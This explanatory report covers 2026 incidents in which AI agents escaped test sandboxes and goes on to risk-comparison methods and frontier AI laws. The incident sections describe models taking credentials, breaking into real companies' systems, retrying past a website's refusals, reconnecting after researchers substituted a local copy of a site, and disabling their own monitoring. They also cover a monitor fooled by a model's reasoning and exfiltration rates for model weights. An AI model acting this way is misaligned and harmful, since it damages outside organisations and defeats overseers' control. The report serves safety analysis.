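|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with a name like that of the fictional target | It took credentials and users' data, and deleted records |
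| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published | It stole a security company's credentials and entered its database |
| Anthropic's internal research model | An unrelated company's online application | It broke into accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the other three |
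| Meta's Muse Spark | Another company's internal systems | It made changes that Meta hasn't described |

In each of these cases the barrier was misconfigured, so the models didn't have to defeat it. An OpenAI model also attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, because the fictional target happened to have the same name. Google traced its own incident to a misconfigured test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a sandbox is isolated.

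Anthropic has since withdrawn part of its first explanation. In July it said the models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. It later judged that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

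The bias also affected one of Anthropic's safeguards. When the company tested a new monitor on the old records, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A monitor that checked only where the network traffic was going wouldn't have had this weakness.

### Health data and incidents since October

In October OpenAI published four more incidents from June, which brought its public list to 19. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that in one of them, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website. The site refused the model's first request, but the model kept trying until it got past the controls. Another agent knew that web access was forbidden but still reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI discovered three of the four only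 in August or September.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access to the country's national health data portal in June, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. This may be the same event as the hospital-bed download. Sözcü doesn't report any damage. It is unclear whether OpenAI had intended those agents to have internet access, so we can't yet count this as a sandbox failure. The portal had its own barrier, and the agents evidently got past it. A hospital with a public website also depends on its own defences, because it has no say in how an AI company builds a sandbox.

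*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that tried to reach the internet by other means after its permitted route failed.

In another October incident, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the real mathematics test, and at first no barrier kept them from it. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution and reconnected to the original. Trajectory Labs says that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

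The US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft traced their November outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity rather than to AI, though IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports speculation that AI had caused them.

### Was access or capability the problem?

*“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) distinguishes the agents that broke through OpenAI's containment from those that used an open connection in Irregular's tests. The two kinds of case support different conclusions about sandboxes.

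In the Irregular cases, access seems to have been the problem. Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems with basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A manager at Forescout argues similarly in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the instructions gave the models one boundary while the network enforced another, a kind of mismatch that security staff have dealt with for decades. Even OpenAI's sandbox had an indirect connection to the internet. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap its tests.

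The Hugging Face case suggests that capable models find ways to gain access that weaker ones would not. A weak model in the same sandbox would probably have downloaded its packages and failed the test. OpenAI's agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the package service knew about, and they found another route within days of OpenAI's repairs. Saxe likewise says that developers have run such tests for years, but the models have become more capable. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

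An experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would put a weaker and a stronger model in identical sandboxes, some with a connection left open and some closed except for a hidden flaw, on a private network where no outsider could be hurt. The results might look like this:

| Breaches in 100 runs (invented figures) | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Connection left open | 30 | 35 |
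| Closed except for a hidden flaw | 0 | 12 |

The top row would support the access reading, because both models use an open connection about equally often, and the bottom row the capability reading. If the stronger model also scored zero in the bottom row, closing connections with ordinary care would be enough, at least for flaws of that difficulty. The researchers would have to give both models the same tools, instructions and time, since OpenAI found that longer reasoning made misconduct more likely. They should also include two models of the same size with different training.

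Developers could check their existing records to see whether older models ran in the same misconfigured environments without attacking anyone. If they did, capability matters even when the connection is open. Anthropic, for example, has run hacking tests since February 2025, and its earliest known breach dates from January 2026.

Anthropic has measured how often different models misbehave in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so newer models are not always more willing to attack. The lower rates may not carry over to the real internet, though, because the newer models took harmful action only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

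On present evidence, the models' access explains the Irregular breaches, and checking the connections before each test would probably have prevented them. Access doesn't fully explain the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had made such checks. A sandbox is therefore good protection against a weak model once someone has verified that it is closed. If a model can discover new software flaws, anyone judging its danger should assume that it may get out, and should ask what it would reach next and who would notice.

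### Control inside AI companies

AI companies also use their own models every day to write code, often with access to the systems that train and monitor those models. These agents can't do their work in a sealed sandbox. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with methods from aviation and other dangerous industries. They define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

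The researchers had no access to any company's internal records, so they described a generic AI company from published safety policies, laws and research. They assumed it already had sandboxes, monitoring and human review of code. They then applied three methods. One, STPA, examines the unsafe commands in a control loop, another looks for missing responsibilities in a written plan, and the third examines how small variations in ordinary work can add up to a hazard.

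Published policies are fairly detailed about technical barriers and much vaguer about who manages them. They describe sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who decides what a sandbox should allow. They name nobody as responsible for pausing or restricting an AI system, or for reporting incidents. One role can temporarily widen a model's use before an audit, but no equivalent role can narrow it. A company may have filled these gaps internally, but outsiders can't verify this.

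The study appeared in June, and OpenAI's account of the following weeks illustrates it well. One team saw the agents misbehave in May, but the people who handled the July incident didn't learn how significant this was. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a test. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Carlucci and colleagues question whether that delay is short enough. At a hypothetical pace of one action every ten seconds, an agent would take 180 actions in half an hour, and 700 agents would take 126,000. At Hugging Face, the agents needed nearly 13 hours to get from one part of a server to administrator access across several clusters, so a pause after 30 minutes would have prevented most of the intrusion. A faster agent, or one that could delete backups, would leave less time to stop it.

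Using the third method, the researchers found a slower danger, in which safeguards gradually weaken through small exceptions to rules that each seem reasonable. Two incidents in October resemble this. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that coding agents weakened safety monitoring during routine work because they took ordinary instructions as permission.

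The study gives no numerical estimate of how likely these failures are, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count and tests of models' behaviour are still immature. According to the study, other analysts would probably also draw the company's control structure differently. In practice, the study is useful as a source of questions, such as who may reduce a sandbox's permissions and whether that person has ever done so.

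### Copies outside the sandbox

A sandbox restricts the copy of a model that runs inside it. The model's parameters are files, and anyone who has them can run another copy without the sandbox.

Isolation usually ends when a model is released. When a company sells access to a closed model, it keeps the parameters, but customers connect the model to their own email, files and equipment. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that a developer can extend an agent's reach without retraining the model, by adding tools, because each tool comes with a description that the model can read. A sandbox test with three tools therefore doesn't cover what the same model could do with thirty tools in a hospital.

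A developer can't recall the parameters of an open-weight model, so releasing them ends isolation permanently. Sandboxing one company's model also doesn't contain similar models elsewhere. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on cyber tasks supports that expectation. Rescorla advises organisations to assume that a model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

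Copies can be hard to track even inside one company. OpenAI had reported that the research model's family had been shut down and its parameters locked away by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also had to stop work on models derived from the original.

A stolen model runs without the developer's sandbox or monitoring, and the thief has no reason to replace either. Carlucci and colleagues treat stolen parameters as a loss of property for the company but as uncontrolled spread for society. One common defence limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the parameters, which protects large models better than small ones. At two bytes per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 1 hour and 48 minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic at one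 megabit per second, the copy takes 75 days, which gives security staff time to notice. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and could be copied in about a day and a half under the same cap. The cap doesn't help if an employee carries the files out on a disk.

An assessor who accepts that a model is sandboxed should record which copies the sandbox covers, who else has the parameters, and when the developer plans to release the model. A frontier model in its final tests may be only weeks from release.

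## Comparing a small connected system with a large sandboxed one

Hospital drug pumps and a frontier model under test could harm people in very different ways, so comparing their danger requires a common scale, such as expected deaths per year. The example below compares 10,000 pumps, all controlled by copies of one small program, with a single frontier model in a sandbox. The inputs are assumptions chosen to show the method, not estimates for real products.

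### Expected deaths a year

Suppose that each pump's controller makes 100 dose decisions a year, which is 1,000,000 for the fleet. One decision in 10,000 is wrong, interlocks stop 99 per cent of the wrong doses, and 5 per cent of the rest are fatal:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 deaths a year

That is one death every 20 years. Without the interlocks there would be 5 deaths every year.

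The pumps also share their software. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a faulty update makes all of them give a dangerous dose at once, and that the interlocks don't help because the update changes them too. If 5 per cent of the doses are again fatal, this adds

0.001 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 0.5 deaths a year

This common-mode failure causes ten times as many expected deaths as the ordinary errors and brings the total to 0.55. The hospital's records would probably not reveal it, because there is a 98 per cent chance that no such update arrives in 20 years. In that case, a safety officer who relied on the records would put the risk at an eleventh of its true value.

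For the frontier model, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that it escapes or that someone misuses it, and a 1 per cent chance that this leads to an event that kills 1,000 people:

0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.2 deaths a year

On these figures, the pumps are almost three times as dangerous as the model. If no update were ever faulty, the pumps would be a quarter as dangerous as the model. If instead the chance of escape or misuse were 50 per cent rather than 2, the model would be expected to cause 5 deaths a year, nine times as many as the pumps.

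### Which inputs reverse the ranking

The ranking reverses when one input passes the value at which the two systems are equally dangerous. For the chance of escape or misuse, that value is 0.55 / (0.01 × 1,000), or 5.5 per cent. The table gives the value at which the ranking reverses for each input when the others stay the same.

| Input | Assumed value | The model becomes the more dangerous system if the value is |
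|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose decisions | 1 in 10,000 | No value is low enough |
| Fatal share of the errors that get through | 5% | Below 1.8% |
| Yearly chance of a faulty update | 0.1% | Below 0.03% |
| Pumps that the update reaches | 10,000 | Below 3,000 |
| Yearly chance of escape or misuse | 2% | Above 5.5% |
| Chance that this leads to the deadly event | 1% | Above 2.75% |
| Deaths in the event | 1,000 | Above 2,750 |

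A more accurate controller can't reverse the ranking, because the faulty update would still cause 0.5 expected deaths even if every ordinary decision were right. Sending each update to 100 pumps first would easily reverse it, provided the hospital noticed a fault before updating the rest. Interlocks that an update can't change would also reverse it easily. If they also stopped 99 per cent of the update's errors, the pumps' total would fall to 0.055 expected deaths.

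The table doesn't include parameter count or training compute, but size affects several of its inputs by changing what the model can do. A larger model in the pumps might make fewer wrong decisions, though that hardly matters here. A more capable model in the sandbox might be better at finding flaws in it, and might also do more damage once outside. Because these effects multiply, if the model is twice as likely to escape and twice as likely to cause the deadly event if it does, expected deaths rise to 0.8 a year, more than for the pumps.

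Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, simulated the escape part of such a calculation. In their model, an agent has to cheat on its test, get out of its sandbox, gain usable access to something, keep that access and go unnoticed. The agent's capability influenced the outcome more than any other input, but this result partly follows from their assumptions, because they built capability into four of the five steps. Their comparison of safeguards is more useful. Combining strong isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation gave the lowest risk in all 300 versions of the model they tried. However, they varied each coefficient by at most 25 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in real estimates.

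### Comparing the worst cases

If the faulty update arrives, it kills about 500 patients. It can't kill more than 10,000, because the hospital's pumps, which are the system's effectors, are attached to only that many people. The limit might be much higher for a regulator, who would have to count every hospital that receives the same update, but the supplier could still work it out from its sales.

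The frontier model has no such limit. The figure of 1,000 deaths describes one event that someone chose to include, but an escaped model could reach effectors that nobody has listed. Stix and colleagues sort loss of control into three degrees and deliberately give no likelihoods for them. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

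One extreme event can dominate the average. Suppose the model also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing 10 million deaths. That adds 10 expected deaths a year, fifty times the model's original total, and nobody could check whether the right figure was one in a million or one in a billion. Counting such events also seems to let anyone win the argument by imagining a bigger disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true of AI as a whole, but it doesn't help someone assessing one model in one sandbox, where the probability may well be tiny.

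A very low estimate needs as much suspicion as a frightening one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose that an engineer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of escape, but there is a 1 per cent chance that she has overlooked something, and in that case the chance of escape is 10 per cent. The overall chance is

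0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong, so a more precise calculation would not help. The Therac-25's manufacturer made this kind of mistake when it left programming errors out of its safety analysis. For a sandbox, a claim much below one in a thousand is only as good as the evidence that nobody has missed a connection.

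### When to use the average and when the worst case

Regulators of other dangerous industries often set one limit for the risk to each individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators set the individual limit at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people vary widely. A British rule for transporting dangerous substances sets the limit at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, while a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels sets it at 1 in a billion.

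Each pump patient has a yearly risk of death of 0.55 / 10,000, or 55 in a million, which far exceeds the usual limit for an individual. If the frontier model's victims could be anyone in a country of 10 million, each person's yearly risk is only 1 in 50 million. But the model's chance of killing 1,000 people is 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000 a year, which is twice the British limit and 200,000 times the Swiss limit. The pumps would probably fail a test of this kind too, because the faulty update kills about 500 people and is five times as likely as the model's event.

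The individual limit is also a poor fit for the pumps, because it usually protects people who live near a hazard and get little from it, whereas the patients need the drug. A hospital should compare their risk of 55 in a million with the risk of having nurses set the doses by hand, which may be higher.

The average loss is a good guide when whoever is judging the danger is responsible for many similar risks, has records to estimate them from, and could recover from the worst loss. A hospital choosing between two pumps is usually in that position for ordinary errors. The worst case should count for more when the loss would be irreversible, when one fault could harm everyone at once, or when the estimates might be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

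A worst case without a probability is of little use, because almost any technology has a terrible one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) places worst-case analysis without probabilities at the lowest of five levels. Analysis at the highest level shows how likely each amount of harm is and how confident the analysts are in those likelihoods. Few people judging a frontier model will ever have that information. A workable compromise is to decide first which losses would be intolerable and how rare they must be, reject any system that can't meet that limit, and choose among the rest by their average loss.

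Some decisions don't depend on the ranking. Many industries set an upper limit above which a risk is unacceptable, and below that limit they require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Sending updates to a few pumps before the rest costs very little, so the hospital should do it whether or not the frontier model is more dangerous.

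### How published models estimate these inputs

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for the misuse of AI. It puts different dangers on a common scale by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that one succeeds and the harm it would do. For biological attacks, it explains only how to estimate the chance of success and gives no numbers for the frequency of attacks or the harm.

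Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model has six inputs: how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. He estimated all six from past cases, comparable events in other fields, surveys and interviews.

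| Scenario | Yearly chance of such an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| AI that coaches attackers in laboratory work and planning, with no new safeguards | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The brackets give Righetti's 90 per cent confidence range. For baseline deaths, the top of the range is about 240 times the bottom, while the pumps and the frontier model differ by a factor of less than three. Eleven reviewers used the same model with their own inputs and estimated 8,000 deaths in the second scenario, with a range from 550 to 250,000. Both scenarios share much of the uncertainty, such as how many people would ever try, so the estimate that AI coaching would multiply the danger several times may be more reliable than either total.

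In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers, each attacker's yearly attempts, the chance of success and the damage done, and asked how each factor would change as AI systems solved harder test problems. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, running the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from the estimated ranges.

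Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts. Nine accepted, but they gave estimates for only one of the study's nine attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five experts, gave estimates for all nine. For the one attack that both groups estimated, they roughly agreed about probabilities but not about quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The human experts also disagreed more with one another about quantities than about probabilities, and their estimates of extreme losses grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

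Both models depend on expert judgement, which researchers can rarely check against what happened. The randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory made such a check possible. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with access to language models would complete the core tasks, but 5 per cent did. The virologists, who had the most relevant knowledge, were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 16 per cent.

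The same people gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the chance that human action would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an overlapping line of research, also found a median of 0.3 per cent a year among experts, for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. But the answers that Parry and colleagues collected varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

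Surveys about AI as a whole give much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. On average, they saw a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took further precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn that such figures summarise expert beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

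A judge can't use any of these numbers in the comparison with the pumps, because they cover every AI model in the world, including those anyone can download. The comparison requires the risk from one model in one sandbox. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this kind of modelling nascent compared with practice in other dangerous industries.

### Do invented probabilities mislead?

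Narayanan and Kapoor think some of these numbers do more harm than good. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that putting a figure on a speculation makes it look like evidence. They are criticizing estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, for which there are no comparable past events. The objection applies fully to the one-in-a-million disaster above. It is weaker for the chance of escape, since companies now have some records of escapes, and weaker still for wrong doses, which a hospital can count.

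Koessler and colleagues add that a company facing a limit on risk has a reason to produce low estimates, and can easily do so when there is little evidence. They suggest asking different people to estimate different steps, so that the person who estimates the chance of escape does not know what figure would get the model approved.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stated probabilities by arguing that they let others track who predicts well. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever someone has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. A safety officer who refuses to estimate the chance that an update is faulty still has to decide whether to install it.

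A judge often doesn't need the exact number. If everyone who has examined the sandbox puts the chance of escape or misuse between 0.5 and 4 per cent, the whole range is below the reversal point of 5.5 per cent, so the pumps remain the greater danger. If the range runs from 1 to 50 per cent, the judge can't rank the systems from the calculation, but can conclude that testing the sandbox is worth more than refining the estimate of the pumps' error rate.

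Reversal points can be falsely reassuring, because each is calculated as if the other inputs were right. If the chance of escape is 4 per cent and the chance of the deadly event is 2 per cent, neither has reached its reversal point, but together they give 0.8 expected deaths, more than the number expected from the pumps. Anyone comparing the systems should therefore also try the pessimistic values together.

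Averaging over a very wide range causes a different problem. Suppose the chance of escape is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.2 or 20 per cent. The model's expected deaths are then 0.002, 0.02 or 2, which average 0.67. By that average the model is more dangerous than the pumps, but in two of the three cases it is far safer. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calls averages misleading in such situations. Someone who wants the fewest expected deaths should still use the average, but should report the three cases with it, because a single test that ruled out 20 per cent would make the model safer than the pumps on average.

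Invented probabilities are useful for finding out what a decision depends on, but they are misleading when someone quotes the total without the range. They are least useful for the frontier model's extreme losses, where a limit on access is easier to justify than any numerical estimate.

### Mistakes that spoil the comparison

The easiest way to get the answer one wants is to compare one system at its worst with the other at its best.

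| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 0.055 deaths a year (interlocks work, and updates go to 100 pumps first) | 5.5 (no interlocks, and updates go to every pump at once) |
| Frontier model | 0.2 (2% chance of escape or misuse) | 5 (50% chance) |

Badly run pumps are 27 times as dangerous as a model in a good sandbox, but a model in a bad sandbox is 90 times as dangerous as well-run pumps. When both systems are well run, the model is nearly four times as dangerous as the pumps. When both are badly run, they are about equally dangerous.

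Another mistake is to change the meaning of "escape" partway through the estimate. AI agents from several companies got into outside computers in 2026, so someone estimating the danger might raise the chance of escape to 50 per cent. But none of those breaches is known to have killed anyone. If "escape" now includes such breaches, the chance that an escape kills 1,000 people must be lower than when the word covered only serious escapes. At 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the expected deaths from the model would be 0.05, not 5.

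"Decision" can cause the same trouble, because the error and fatality rates have to come from the same kind of decision as the count. An insulin controller that sends a command every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and 10,000 controllers make over a billion. Multiplying that count by the error and fatality rates above would give more than 50 deaths a year, even though most of those doses are far too small to kill anyone.

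Test results also depend on how long the test lasts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) warns that a failure rate measured at one fixed limit on an agent's steps doesn't give the chance of failure per attempt. If an agent breaks out in 10 per cent of 100-step runs and the risk is the same at every step, it will break out in about 65 per cent of 1,000-step runs.

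A percentage increase in risk means little without the starting level. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. An assessor should compare the extra deaths that each system causes, which requires deciding what would happen without that system. If two competing developers each argue that the other would release an equally dangerous model anyway, both can claim to add no risk.

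A yearly figure for a sandboxed model assumes that it stays in the sandbox all year. If the developer releases it after six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks need a separate estimate.

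## Choosing which AI systems to regulate

A safety officer can compare two particular systems, but a legislature has to decide in advance which systems a law will cover, including many that nobody has built yet. Lawmakers have chosen which systems to cover by the computation used to train a model, by the company that trains it, and by what people use the system for.

| Rule | What it covers | Dates |
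|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | AI in listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and in regulated products such as medical devices | Duties start in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products |
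| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Signed in September 2025 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The same two tests as in California | Enacted in July 2026 |

### By training compute

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs to the US government and to disclose how they managed risk and cybersecurity. Rahman also records that the reporting threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. No model on the market in 2023 had reached the general threshold. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* names Grok 3 as the first to pass it. Grok 3 was released in February 2025, a month after the order ended.

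The EU's threshold is ten times lower but more flexible. A developer can escape the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The Commission may also consider other measures, including parameter count, test results and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model, according to a description quoted in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold.

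A compute test used as a first filter spares small firms, but it misses narrow controllers and capable models trained with little compute. Over time it also catches too many models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Counting operations is simple only if the law specifies which ones count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a statute would have to settle. Does the total include the computation that generated synthetic training text, or a failed run that the developer had to restart? If a covered model discovers a better design, does a small model built to that design count too? States could answer differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

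According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois counts the operations used for material modifications to an earlier model as well as those used in the original training run. This can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the main run, and later training makes up 15 per cent of the total. The total is then 9 × 10²⁵ / 0.85, or about 1.06 × 10²⁶, which is just over the threshold, although the main run alone is under it.

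### SB 1047 and the veto

The dispute over whether size is the right test was sharpest in California in 2024, when the legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it also covered versions that another company had spent at least $10 million developing or modifying.

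The bill would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training such a model. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", which Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required developers to hire outside auditors, and companies renting out large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. A new state board would have overseen the rules.

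Under the bill, a developer whose model caused death, injury or certain other harms could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would also have made companies legally liable for harms their models caused.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for the most basic functions.

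GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied to the argument for the veto. He thought the state had to either require developers to build systems safely or let them build unsafe ones and restrict what people do with them. He rejected restrictions on use because nobody could enforce them on users, let alone on the systems.

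Newsom's point about small models is a reason to add rules for them, but not to leave the largest models without any. Small models can produce convincing fraud and political messages, but SB 1047 addressed mass casualties and very costly damage, and his point is only partly supported for those harms. Specialised biological models might contribute to them, although the evidence is thin, and the longest network attacks have so far needed frontier models. His objection about deployment was stronger, because a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations doesn't distinguish a model that runs a chatbot from one that runs a power station. However, a use-based rule would not have covered a dangerous model before its developer put it to use.

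### What California enacted instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
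|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Money test | More than $100 million to train the model | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for most duties |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Power to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
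| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Large developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Smaller companies that meet the compute test must report incidents too, but their public reports need to include little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

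SB 53 has developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and lets the state penalise them for breaking their own framework, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that the law doesn't make developers liable for downstream harm. The advocacy group ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

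SB 53 kept the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most prominently. It uses the same compute threshold, doesn't cover smaller specialised models, and applies regardless of whether a system is used in a hospital or an office. Its lighter duties explain his change of mind better than its choice of models does. However, California's technology department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. Newsom had also signed more than a dozen other bills on particular AI risks in the month before he vetoed SB 1047.

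### By developer

Illinois copied California's tests but required more of large developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that they must hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement California dropped from SB 53. From January 2028 they must also publish a safety framework. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

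Both states apply a compute test before they consider a company's revenue, so a company with $10 billion in revenue and no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is exempt. Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a start-up that spent $2 billion on training before selling anything would get the lighter duties. Both states count the revenue of affiliates, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the revenue test by splitting itself up.

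Ball and Ramakrishnan want the company to be the main trigger for regulation. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare frontier developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. Drugs don't usually change this way after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

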